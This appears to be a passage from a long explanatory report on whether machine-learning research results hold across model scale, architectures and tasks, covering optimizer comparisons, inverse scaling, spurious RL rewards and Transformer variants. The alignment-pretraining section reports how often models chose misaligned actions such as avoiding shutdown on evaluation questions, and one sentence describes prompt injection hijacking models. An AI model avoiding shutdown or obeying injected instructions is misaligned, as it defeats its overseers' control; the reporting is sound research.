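Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimizer on their smallest model, which was 512 numbers wide. Their largest was three times as wide, so under these rules AdamW's learning rate falls to a third, while Muon's stays the same in most layers. They also reduced weight decay in proportion to width, a rule based on experiments rather than the derivation. Tuning on the smallest model saves a great deal of compute, because at 20 tokens per parameter, a run of the largest model takes about 54 times as much compute as a run of the smallest.

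They then deliberately tried wrong rules. When they reduced both Muon's learning rate and its weight decay in proportion to width, which works well for AdamW, Muon's advantage at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. So a badly adjusted setting can make an advantage seem to fade as models grow when it really doesn't.

muP isn't exact. The derivation describes what happens as width approaches infinity, and at realistic widths the best learning rate still drifted for some matrix-based optimizers. The researchers largely corrected this by splitting large matrices into blocks of fixed size, or by explicitly rescaling each update to the right strength. They also caution that a larger study with Adam, AdamW's predecessor, found that muP can set the learning rate considerably too high, and that models more than ten times as wide as the tuned one may need a further correction.

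### Why the studies still disagree

The table compares the conditions for the largest models in each study.

| | Wen and colleagues | Semenov and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.2 billion | 720 million | 1.4 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 20 to 160 | about 11 to 67 | 20 |
| Tokens per batch | at least 400,000 | 1 million | about 120,000 |
| Source of the settings | formulas fitted to smaller models | search guided by smaller models | muP, from the smallest model |
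| Result | Muon 1.1 times as fast as AdamW | AdEMAMix and MARS best | Muon 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW |

Small differences in loss have a large effect on these speedup figures. Qiu and colleagues point out that loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. By the same conversion, the gap between speedups of 1.1 and 1.4 corresponds to only about a 1.2% difference in loss. In Wen and colleagues' example of tuning AdamW, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch lowered the loss by 1.1%, from 3.298 to 3.263. Failing to tune these two settings could therefore account for nearly the whole disagreement.

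The available hardware also influenced the results. Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size explains much of their disagreement with Semenov and colleagues, whose most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of roughly 20,000 to 100,000 tokens. Small batches give noisy error signals, which favours optimizers like AdEMAMix and MARS that average out the noise. Wen's team ran 128 chips in parallel and needed batches of at least 400,000 tokens to use them fully, whereas Semenov's team seems to have used between one and eight GPUs. At 720 million parameters, Semenov's team also used large batches, but with learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, while Wen's team generally found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked best for a slightly smaller model.

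The conflict between findings of a fading advantage and a steady one is harder to resolve. Qiu and colleagues think the mixed findings come mainly from poorly chosen settings for larger models. The design of the earlier study gives this some support. Wen and colleagues checked their formulas with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters and came within 0.003 of the best loss, but only for AdamW. If the formula for Muon was slightly wrong, Muon's measured advantage would have shrunk. Qiu's team checked all four of their optimizers at larger sizes by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, and none of these changes helped.

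This doesn't prove that the advantage is steady. Qiu's team never tested the earlier study's exact settings, and they tuned the remaining hyperparameters only on their smallest model. They also used small batches and trained their largest models on only 20 tokens per parameter. Training length matters because, among the smaller models in Wen's study, matrix-based optimizers gained more from longer training, but Muon lost its lead to SOAP in the longest runs. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) criticises summaries of optimizer gains at fixed compute because they combine model size and amount of data into one quantity.

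### What would decide between them

A good test would be a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens, because the two studies imply opposite results at that size. Wen's team predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW, whereas a continued 1.4-fold advantage would make Muon's loss roughly 1.7% lower. Researchers would have to tune both optimizers at that size, without relying on a formula or scaling rule. Trying five learning rates for each optimizer and repeating each one's best run with two more seeds would take 14 runs, or 8.2e22 FLOP. At the usual prices, that is about 57,000 GPU-hours and $115,000. Varying weight decay and batch size as well would easily multiply these figures by five or ten.

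Academic teams often can't afford to tune optimizers thoroughly on large models. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), which proposes two improved versions of Muon, stops at 1.2 billion parameters and leaves 3 and 7 billion parameter models to future work because of the compute and tuning they would need. *ARO* (2026), a comparison that extends to 8 billion parameters, calls exhaustive tuning prohibitively expensive for large models with long training runs.

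Several studies from 2026 bear on the question, though none is this exact test. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) has the largest language models among them. It compares Muon and AdamW on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One had 30 billion parameters, used 3 billion per token and trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other had 72 billion, used 8 billion per token and trained on 1 trillion. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both, and its lead grew with larger batches. This makes it less likely that Muon's advantage disappears at around 7 billion parameters. However, these models differ from those in the dispute in both design and training length, and a better benchmark score doesn't show whether the speedup is nearer 1.1 or 1.4.

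*Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) trained a small model of a different architecture, with 130 million parameters, on 19 times the compute-optimal amount of text. Muon's lead in loss narrowed to 0.017 but didn't disappear. The comparison used a single seed and held all other hyperparameters fixed, so it doesn't rule out chance or uneven tuning.

Whether Muon is faster than AdamW also depends on how speed is measured. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested models of a type common in image and video generation, with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon kept its advantage per training step at all four sizes, but each step took longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less actual time. Wen and colleagues counted tokens and Qiu and colleagues counted the FLOP of the model itself, so neither measure includes this extra time, though both teams cite earlier work indicating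 that good programming can keep it small.

A lower pretraining loss may not lead to a better final model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that, with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW perform better after fine-tuning than models trained with Muon. AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. If this holds more widely, the 14 runs at 7 billion parameters would settle which optimizer reaches a lower loss, but developers would also need to fine-tune the models before choosing an optimizer.

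## Effects that change size or direction as models grow

With careful tuning, a thousand pairs of runs with different seeds could measure very precisely how much a method helps a 100-million-parameter model. But if the gain changes with size, as Muon's disputed advantage over AdamW may, those runs don't show how much the method helps at 10 billion parameters. Small runs at several sizes can reveal a trend, but researchers then have to assume that it continues at larger sizes.

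### Four ways a gain can behave

Researchers usually split the loss into two parts. One is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss, which tends to fall as a power of the training compute C. Suppose it is a × C^−α for an old method and b × C^−β for a new one. To find how much compute the old method needs to match the new one, set the two losses equal, solve for the old method's compute and divide by C:

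gain = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

This is the compute-equivalent gain again, but as a function of compute instead of a single number. The gain is constant if the exponents α and β are equal, grows with compute if the new method has the larger exponent, and shrinks if it has the smaller one. The table gives a made-up example of each case.

| Case | Old exponent | New exponent | Gain at 1e18 FLOP | Gain at 1e21 | Gain at 1e24 |
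|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shrinking | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Growing | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Reversal | 0.05 | 0.045 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

A gain below 1 means the new method is worse. Under this formula, any two methods with different exponents swap places at some level of compute, so a gain that shrinks as compute grows will eventually fall below 1, even if no experiment has reached that level yet.

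In the growing case, the two methods tie at 1e18 FLOP, and the formula simplifies to (C/1e18)^0.2. At 1e24 FLOP, a million times as much compute, the new method's reducible loss falls to (1e6)^−0.06, or 44%, of its value at the tie. The old method needs 1.6e25 FLOP to reach the same loss, 16 times as much.

A researcher who compares the two methods at 1e18 FLOP finds no difference. At 1e17 the gain is 0.63, so the new method looks worse and would probably be dropped. Testing at both 1e17 and 1e19 would help, but the ratio of their reducible losses changes by less than 5% over that range, and uneven tuning could easily hide that change.

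The gain of 16 is measured from the new method's budget. The gain is only 10 when measured from an old-method run of 1e24 FLOP, which the new method matches with 1e23 FLOP. Papers use both conventions, so two papers can report different gains from identical curves.

### Looking for a 22,000-fold gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used data on hundreds of published models to estimate how much training methods had improved (*Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024). Their estimate implies that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They considered whether newer methods also had better scaling exponents, but judged this effect negligible and left it out of their main model.

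Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the same gain by experiment. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest reduction in compute, a factor of 1.87, came from normalising the numbers inside the model before each processing step instead of after it. A newer way of marking token positions reduced compute by a factor of 1.44, and the choice between common learning rate schedules changed it by less than 5%.

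They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network Transformers replaced. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. All the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separately measured gains predicts 21.7, so the components' effects overlap considerably. Even after including published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, they reached only about 76. The figure of 22,000 is nearly 300 times larger.

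Then they trained both kinds of model at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs, and tuned the learning rate separately for each kind. The LSTM's reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.067 and the Transformer's with 0.093. A Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's. This suggests that the smaller improvements since 2017 give a roughly constant gain, while the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers about doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

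Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Dividing compute between model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, rather than as Kaplan and colleagues do, contributes another factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360, which is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate.

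If this is right, the measured rate of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers trained with more compute each year. Even if nobody invents anything, their efficiency seems to improve by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but it doesn't improve at all when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

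The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, which is very little for a claim about models at 1e22 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total gain would change if the gap between the two curves' exponents were 25% smaller or larger. They kept the curves fixed at 1e16 FLOP, where they had data, and the gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. So the experiments are decent evidence that the gain grows, but weak evidence of how large it becomes.

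The LSTM's exponent might also improve with better tuning, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, though they did check that LSTMs with two layers performed worse than those with one.

Anson Ho, the first author of the 22,000-fold estimate, discusses the study in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. He gives the study's result considerable weight and concedes that his own model assumed progress depended only on time. But he objects that the LSTM runs stopped below 1e17 FLOP, so the conclusions involve extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. He also thinks better training data explains much of the progress.

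*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Patel and Han combined model recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with up to 1e19 FLOP. At that budget, newer data gave a gain of 12.0 on a set of fairly easy benchmarks, and newer recipes gave 3.7. This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because even the oldest recipe, GPT-2, was a Transformer. Patel and Han also warn that they could have missed gains that appear only at larger scale, and that better data may matter less for larger models.

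A direct test could be inexpensive. Training LSTMs with 1e20 FLOP would shorten the extrapolation from five orders of magnitude to about two. Eight such runs, each with a different learning rate, would take about 560 GPU-hours in total, or $1,100, at the usual 40% utilisation. LSTMs would probably take several times longer because they process tokens in order, which makes poor use of chips designed for parallel work, but the test would still be inexpensive at $10,000.

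### When the design of a study decides the direction

Gundlach and colleagues count the switch to mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that twofold is too low and that the gain grows with compute. Earlier research had suggested that the gain shrinks with compute.

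Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, studied mixture-of-experts models across five orders of magnitude in size. Their results implied that ordinary models would overtake mixture-of-experts models above about a trillion parameters. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, trace this prediction to the earlier study's use of a fixed amount of training text. With a fixed amount of text, larger models are increasingly undertrained, and this hurts mixture-of-experts models more. When Krajewski and colleagues chose the best training length for each model, the advantage of mixture-of-experts grew with compute instead of reversing.

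Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* and also found that the gain grows with compute. Their formula predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 1e22 FLOP for one design. They tested this by training a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion, both on a trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. Comparing one pair of models can confirm the size of the gain at one budget, but not that it keeps growing. Forethought also cites a 20-fold gain at only 1e20 FLOP from Krajewski and colleagues, so the two studies agree that the gain grows but differ on how large it is.

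### Scores that fall and then rise

Performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest with a $250,000 prize pool, invited people to find such tasks. It received more than eighty submissions and gave awards to eleven.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes one such effect, called hindsight neglect. A model reads about a bet and must judge from the odds whether taking it was a good decision. It first sees worked examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The final question breaks this pattern, for instance with a good bet that lost. Small models guess at random, but models trained with around 1e22 FLOP do worse than random, presumably because they have learned the pattern and judge the bet by its outcome.

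*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested all eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and took 2.5e24 FLOP to train, about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. As the models grew, scores on six others fell and then rose, and scores on the last rose throughout.

The researchers suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task, such as judging a bet by whether it won. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models learn to ignore the distractor. They didn't test this explanation. They also note that the largest model often did no better than the smallest, so a score that has started to rise can still be poor.

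Before PaLM, a researcher could have tested every available model, found that scores fell steadily with size, and reasonably concluded that larger models would do even worse. Testing more small models wouldn't have corrected that conclusion. At the prices used earlier, training one model the size of the largest PaLM costs about $3.5 million.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023), the paper on the contest, reports the opposite pattern for prompt injection, in which text that a model is supposed to process contains instructions meant to hijack it. As models grew, they first got better at resisting these instructions and then got worse.

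Inverse scaling still occurs in recent models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested open models with up to 405 billion parameters and found 115 benchmark problems on which larger models did worse, averaging 41.5% against 66.1% for small models. The problems were selected because they showed this pattern, so some of the gap is probably luck. They made up only 4 to 11% of each benchmark. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined models that handle both images and text, using 375 cases in which a smaller model had beaten a larger one. When the models had to reason step by step before answering, the smaller model's typical advantage disappeared, but it still did clearly better in 96 cases.

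### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to reason step by step. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the Google paper that made the method well known, found that it helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. In the U-shaped scaling study, Wei and colleagues found that the method helped PaLM models with 8 billion parameters or more on almost all tasks, but lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's scores on several.

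The threshold depends on training as well as size. The DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters from the previous section solves competition problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, which it learned from the output of a much larger model. The early result was correct for the models of its day, but it would have been wrong to conclude that small models can't reason in steps, or to try the method on a small model in 2022 and give up on the method.

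In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues listed many abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, which they called emergent. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If this is true in general, researchers can't even use small experiments to decide which questions to ask about large models.

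Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that some of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers, which can make steady improvement look like a sudden new ability. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. When p rises from 80% to 90% to 99%, the score rises from 11% to 35% to 90%. At 50% per token, the score is only 0.1%, so the model will usually get zero on a test with a few hundred questions.

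Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic, giving partial credit for answers that were nearly right, and the sharp jumps became smooth curves.

The criticism has limits, though. The jump is real for someone who needs a correct sum or a working program, because partial credit doesn't help them. A smooth curve can also change direction. The contest scored the prompt injection task by loss, which has no cutoff between right and wrong, and performance still rose and then fell as models grew.

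### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known claim that the ranking of methods changes with scale is in "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first, but that these systems have then lost to general methods that make better use of growing compute. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In terms of the four cases, he claims that the gain from built-in human knowledge tends to shrink and eventually reverse.

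Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied this idea to training text. Developers normally filter web pages heavily, keeping only the small part they consider good. The researchers compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with five filtered versions by training models of several sizes on each, repeating the text many times.

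For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, four of the five filters beat the unfiltered text even after 100 billion tokens of training. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five. The researchers suggest that a large model has enough capacity to learn from good and bad text separately, while in a small one they interfere. Filtering also leaves less text to learn from. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so training a large model on it repeats the same text many times.

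These results support Sutton's claim, but they also illustrate a serious objection, which is that the essay doesn't say how much compute the general method needs to outperform the alternatives, and a researcher has to choose a method for a particular budget. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat a standard filter at around 1e30 FLOP. They put the largest training runs so far at about 5e26 FLOP, which is 2,000 times less. Until training runs reach that scale, a developer who stopped filtering because of the bitter lesson would probably end up with a worse model.

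The estimate of 1e30 is uncertain. Mohri and colleagues calculated it in two ways and got similar answers, but both calculations used the same set of runs. The largest sample in those runs had 10 billion tokens, 1/24,000 of the full collection.

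## Showing that a result holds for other models, data and tasks

The setting where someone uses a result can differ from the original experiment in architecture, training text and tasks, as well as in model size. A single comparison can show that a technique improved one model, with one architecture and one training text, on one set of tests. It doesn't establish that the technique improves language models in general, which include models that other developers trained on other text, or that it helps on tasks nobody has tried yet.

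In *Which research results will generalize?* (Grosse, 2014), the machine learning researcher Roger Grosse argued that findings of the form "algorithm A works better than algorithm B" probably won't carry over to new situations, because the best choice depends on factors such as the size and noisiness of the data. He expected knowledge about trade-offs to last longer, such as knowing that one method is more accurate than another but needs more compute. But developers still have to choose between A and B, so researchers keep making such claims, and supporting them takes tests in many settings.

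### How the runs multiply

Suppose researchers want to test a new training method on every combination of four model sizes, three architectures and three datasets. Each of the 36 combinations needs runs of the new method and a baseline, with three seeds per method, so the full plan has 216 runs. Repeating it in three languages would bring the total to 648.

Researchers could instead pick one standard setup and change one thing at a time. The standard setup, three other sizes, two other architectures and two other datasets make eight combinations, or 48 runs at six runs each. With the sizes used earlier (125 million to 1 billion parameters) and the smallest model as the standard, this takes about 700 GPU-hours and costs $1,400, compared with 6,000 GPU-hours and $12,000 for the full plan. Compute falls by a larger share than the number of runs because only six of the full plan's 54 runs of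 the largest model remain.

The shorter plan assumes that the dimensions don't interact. Say the method gains 2 points in the standard setup, 1.5 with another architecture and 1.5 with a larger model. Each change reduces the gain by half a point, so with both changes the method should gain 1 point. The true figure could be 3 or −3, and the researchers wouldn't find out, because this is one of the 28 combinations, out of 36, that they never train.

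Whether the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grew or shrank with model size depended on how researchers set the amount of training text. Someone who varied model size and the amount of text one at a time could easily have missed this.

### Random rewards that worked on one family

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train ten models on mathematics problems. This method makes rewarded answers more likely, and the training program normally rewards only correct ones. The researchers also tried four worse rewards, including one decided by a coin toss. The table shows how each reward changed the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, on MATH-500, a test with 500 problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

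| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of these rewards. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse when a coin toss decided the reward or when wrong answers earned it. The OLMo models improved substantially only when correct answers earned the reward.

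Training ten models with each of five rewards takes 50 runs, even without repetition. Training only the two Qwen2.5-Math models would have taken ten runs, but the results would have suggested that random rewards teach language models mathematics and that checking the answers adds only about 8 points.

Many papers on reinforcement learning could have made this kind of mistake, because they drew their conclusions mainly or only from Qwen models. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority vote and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but often didn't improve the others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives a similar example with faulty rewards. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with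 76% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

### Why random rewards might help at all

The original explanation was that the Qwen2.5-Math models often write Python code while working on a problem, even though they can't run it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with any of the spurious rewards, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its answers.

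More frequent use of code can explain only part of the gain. If accuracy with and without code stayed the same and the share of answers with code rose to 90%, the score would rise from 49.4% to 57.6%, or about 8 of the 21 points gained from the coin toss.

In a revised version from February 2026, Shao and colleagues argue that the training algorithm strengthens such habits. The algorithm stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved by a set proportion, say 20%. A token with a probability of 10% can therefore rise to 12% or fall to 8%. A token at 90% can fall to 72%, but it would reach 100% before hitting the upper limit. The limit cuts off some downward pushes on likely tokens but no upward ones, so even random rewards can make a model do more of what it already does.

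Other researchers questioned the size of the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and found that most had reported starting scores well below those from official or standardised tests. Some of the apparent improvement may come from models learning to answer in the format the test expects. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, puts the properly measured starting score at 64.3%. The coin-toss run finished at 70.8%, so its gain would shrink from 21.4 points to 6.5.

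The test questions may also have been in the Qwen models' pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues this and reports that only correct rewards gave steady gains on a newly created dataset. The original paper also has some evidence of this. On the 2024 AIME, coin-toss rewards raised scores by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, written after the cutoff for the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage and the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Scores on these short competitions are noisy, though.

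Memorised questions don't explain all the gains either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) found gains without contamination, and argued that accurate models benefit more because they produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. The task also matters. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, even though it almost never wrote code.

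Even the finding that OLMo models don't benefit now needs qualifying. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun adding more specialised text. They trained each version 16 times, using the same sampled answers and the same random rewards for both, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. When the answers were sampled from the earlier version, that version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. The later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80%. With so much variation, a single run could easily have suggested that random rewards don't work on this model.

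Mao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on what a model is already close to being able to do. That seems right, but it describes the effect more than it explains it, and no explanation so far covers every result. The 2026 ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* gives less controversial practical advice, which is to test several model families and include a random-reward run as a control. The control takes only one more run per model and can expose a gain that has little to do with the reward.

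### Transformer changes that did not carry over

Research on architectures had the same problem years earlier. Researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the Transformer, but developers had adopted few of them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 of them in a single codebase at Google and compared them with a 223-million-parameter baseline (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021).

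For each variant, they did one full pretraining run and five shorter ones to measure noise. They then fine-tuned it on three tasks and separately trained it to translate English into German. That is about ten training runs per variant, or more than 400 in total.

Most changes didn't meaningfully help. The ones that did were mostly small adjustments, changes that made the model larger or slower, or ideas first developed in the same codebase. The last group suggests that some improvements depend on details of the software. Results also varied by task. A change called transparent attention slightly improved translation, from 26.6 to 26.8 on the standard scale, but cut the score on a set of language understanding tests from 71.7 to 54.3.

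One objection is that the researchers kept nearly all hyperparameters fixed, which favours the baseline. Narang and colleagues reply that a useful change shouldn't need special settings, and that some of the changes should have happened to work well with the settings they used. They also tried to improve one variant, the Universal Transformer, by testing 25 configurations. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. Given how much tuning mattered for optimizers, the results show that most of the changes fail as drop-in replacements, but they might still work with tuning.

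Two of the small changes that did help, a new activation function called SwiGLU and a simpler way of normalising the numbers inside the model, are now standard. They are part of the baseline in Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, which tests 19 newer changes on models with 1.2 billion parameters. (The paper's count of 20 includes the baseline.)

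After correcting for the number of comparisons, Zhao and colleagues found that two of the 19 changes were reliably better than the baseline, by 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points averaged over 12 benchmarks. Without the correction, 19 independent tests with a 5% error rate would have about a 62% chance of producing at least one false success. One of the two successful changes then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds. The researchers would have missed some of the harmful changes if they had measured only loss. Sigmoid attention, for example, raised the loss by 2.4% but lowered average accuracy by 16 points.

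The study's negative results also have limits. Like the earlier study, it used the same settings throughout. One change that failed in its tests, HyperConnections, had worked in a much larger model, and the study's codebase supported only part of the HyperConnections design.

### Scope and confidence

Zhao and colleagues ran three seeds for only two of the changes at 1.2 billion parameters. They say that two extra seeds for each of the other four promising changes, eight more runs in total, were beyond their budget. Based on their reported training times, those eight runs would have taken about 1,000 chip-hours, slightly less than a single run at 3 billion parameters. So they used compute to broaden their claim when they could have used it to make the claim more reliable.

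Repeated runs make researchers more confident about the setting they tested. Testing other settings widens the scope of what they can claim, and a simple model shows why one can't replace the other. Suppose a method's true gain varies between model families with a standard deviation of τ, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ. If researchers test k families with n seeds per method, the standard error of the average gain is

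√(τ²/k + 2σ²/(kn))

Extra seeds shrink only the second term. Here are three ways of using 24 runs when τ is 1 point and σ is half a point:

| Families | Seeds per method in each family | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.35 |

With one family, even a million seeds would leave a standard error of 1 point on the average gain across families. Twelve families with one seed each give the best estimate of that average but a poor estimate for each family, because the choice of seed alone gives each family's gain a standard error of 0.7 points. A researcher who sees the method fail on Llama wouldn't know whether Llama is different or the run was unlucky.

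The formula also assumes that the tested families are a fair sample of those the claim covers. Researchers usually test the models they can download, which may differ from the rest in ways that affect the result.

### Training on text about well-behaved AI

Repeating an experiment and extending it to other models, data and tasks both take the most compute when the experiment changes pretraining data. Geodesic Research, an AI safety group in Cambridge, wanted to know whether models behave worse because their training text contains so many stories and articles about AI behaving badly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Alignment here means that an AI system acts as its developers intend, and alignment pretraining means choosing pretraining data to encourage this.

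Each version trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text. One version used this data unchanged, and another used it with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added about 1% synthetic text, written by other language models, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave either badly or well.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 test questions, basing them on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown. Of these questions, 2,671 are based on articles and similar material, and the synthetic text covered situations like the ones they describe. The other 1,503 are based on textbooks and had no matching synthetic text, so they test whether the effect generalises. The table shows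 how often each version chose the misaligned action before any further training.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four versions then went through the same post-training, first fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version with positive text chose the misaligned action on 9% of article questions and the unchanged version on 34%, so they still differed by 25 points. This difference came with a loss of up to 4 points in average performance on seven ordinary benchmarks.

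The evidence that negative text does harm is much weaker. Adding it raised misalignment by 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model with extra negative text was less misaligned than the unchanged model.

Tice and colleagues trained each version with a single seed, so their error bars show variation between eight wordings of the prompt, not between training runs. The fall from 45% to 9% is unlikely to be luck, especially as they also found large falls when they added the positive text only near the end of training. The 6-point rise could more easily be luck, and repeated runs are needed to check it.

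Running more seeds wouldn't show how far the result extends. The researchers tested one model size, one main source of web text and only English. They left out the reinforcement learning that developers now use to train reasoning models. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task with real tools, which models this small can't do. The researchers chose to use their compute on several kinds of training data instead of on fewer, more capable models.

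Each full run took about 20,000 H100-hours, or $40,000 at the price used earlier. Training all four versions with two more seeds would cost $320,000. Testing them on three sources of web text with three seeds each would take 36 runs and cost $1.4 million, all at one model size. Training a model ten times larger on ten times as much text would cost about $4 million per run.

A cheaper place to start is a variant in which the researchers trained the finished unchanged model on another billion tokens, half of them positive synthetic text. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such text throughout. At the same GPU time per token, the extra stage takes about 36 GPU-hours, so ten seeds would cost less than $1,000, excluding post-training. Those runs would share one pretrained model, so they couldn't show whether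 luck in its original training affected the result, but researchers could apply the same stage to finished models from other developers.

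## How much compute goes into finding what works

The compute described so far was mostly for published experiments. Before those experiments, researchers usually try ideas that fail, search for good settings and track down bugs, and few papers report the compute this takes. Accounts from a few companies and open projects show how much this work can add to the total.

### What companies spend on final runs

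A final run is the training run that produces a model a company releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research compute at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, the latter two being Chinese developers.

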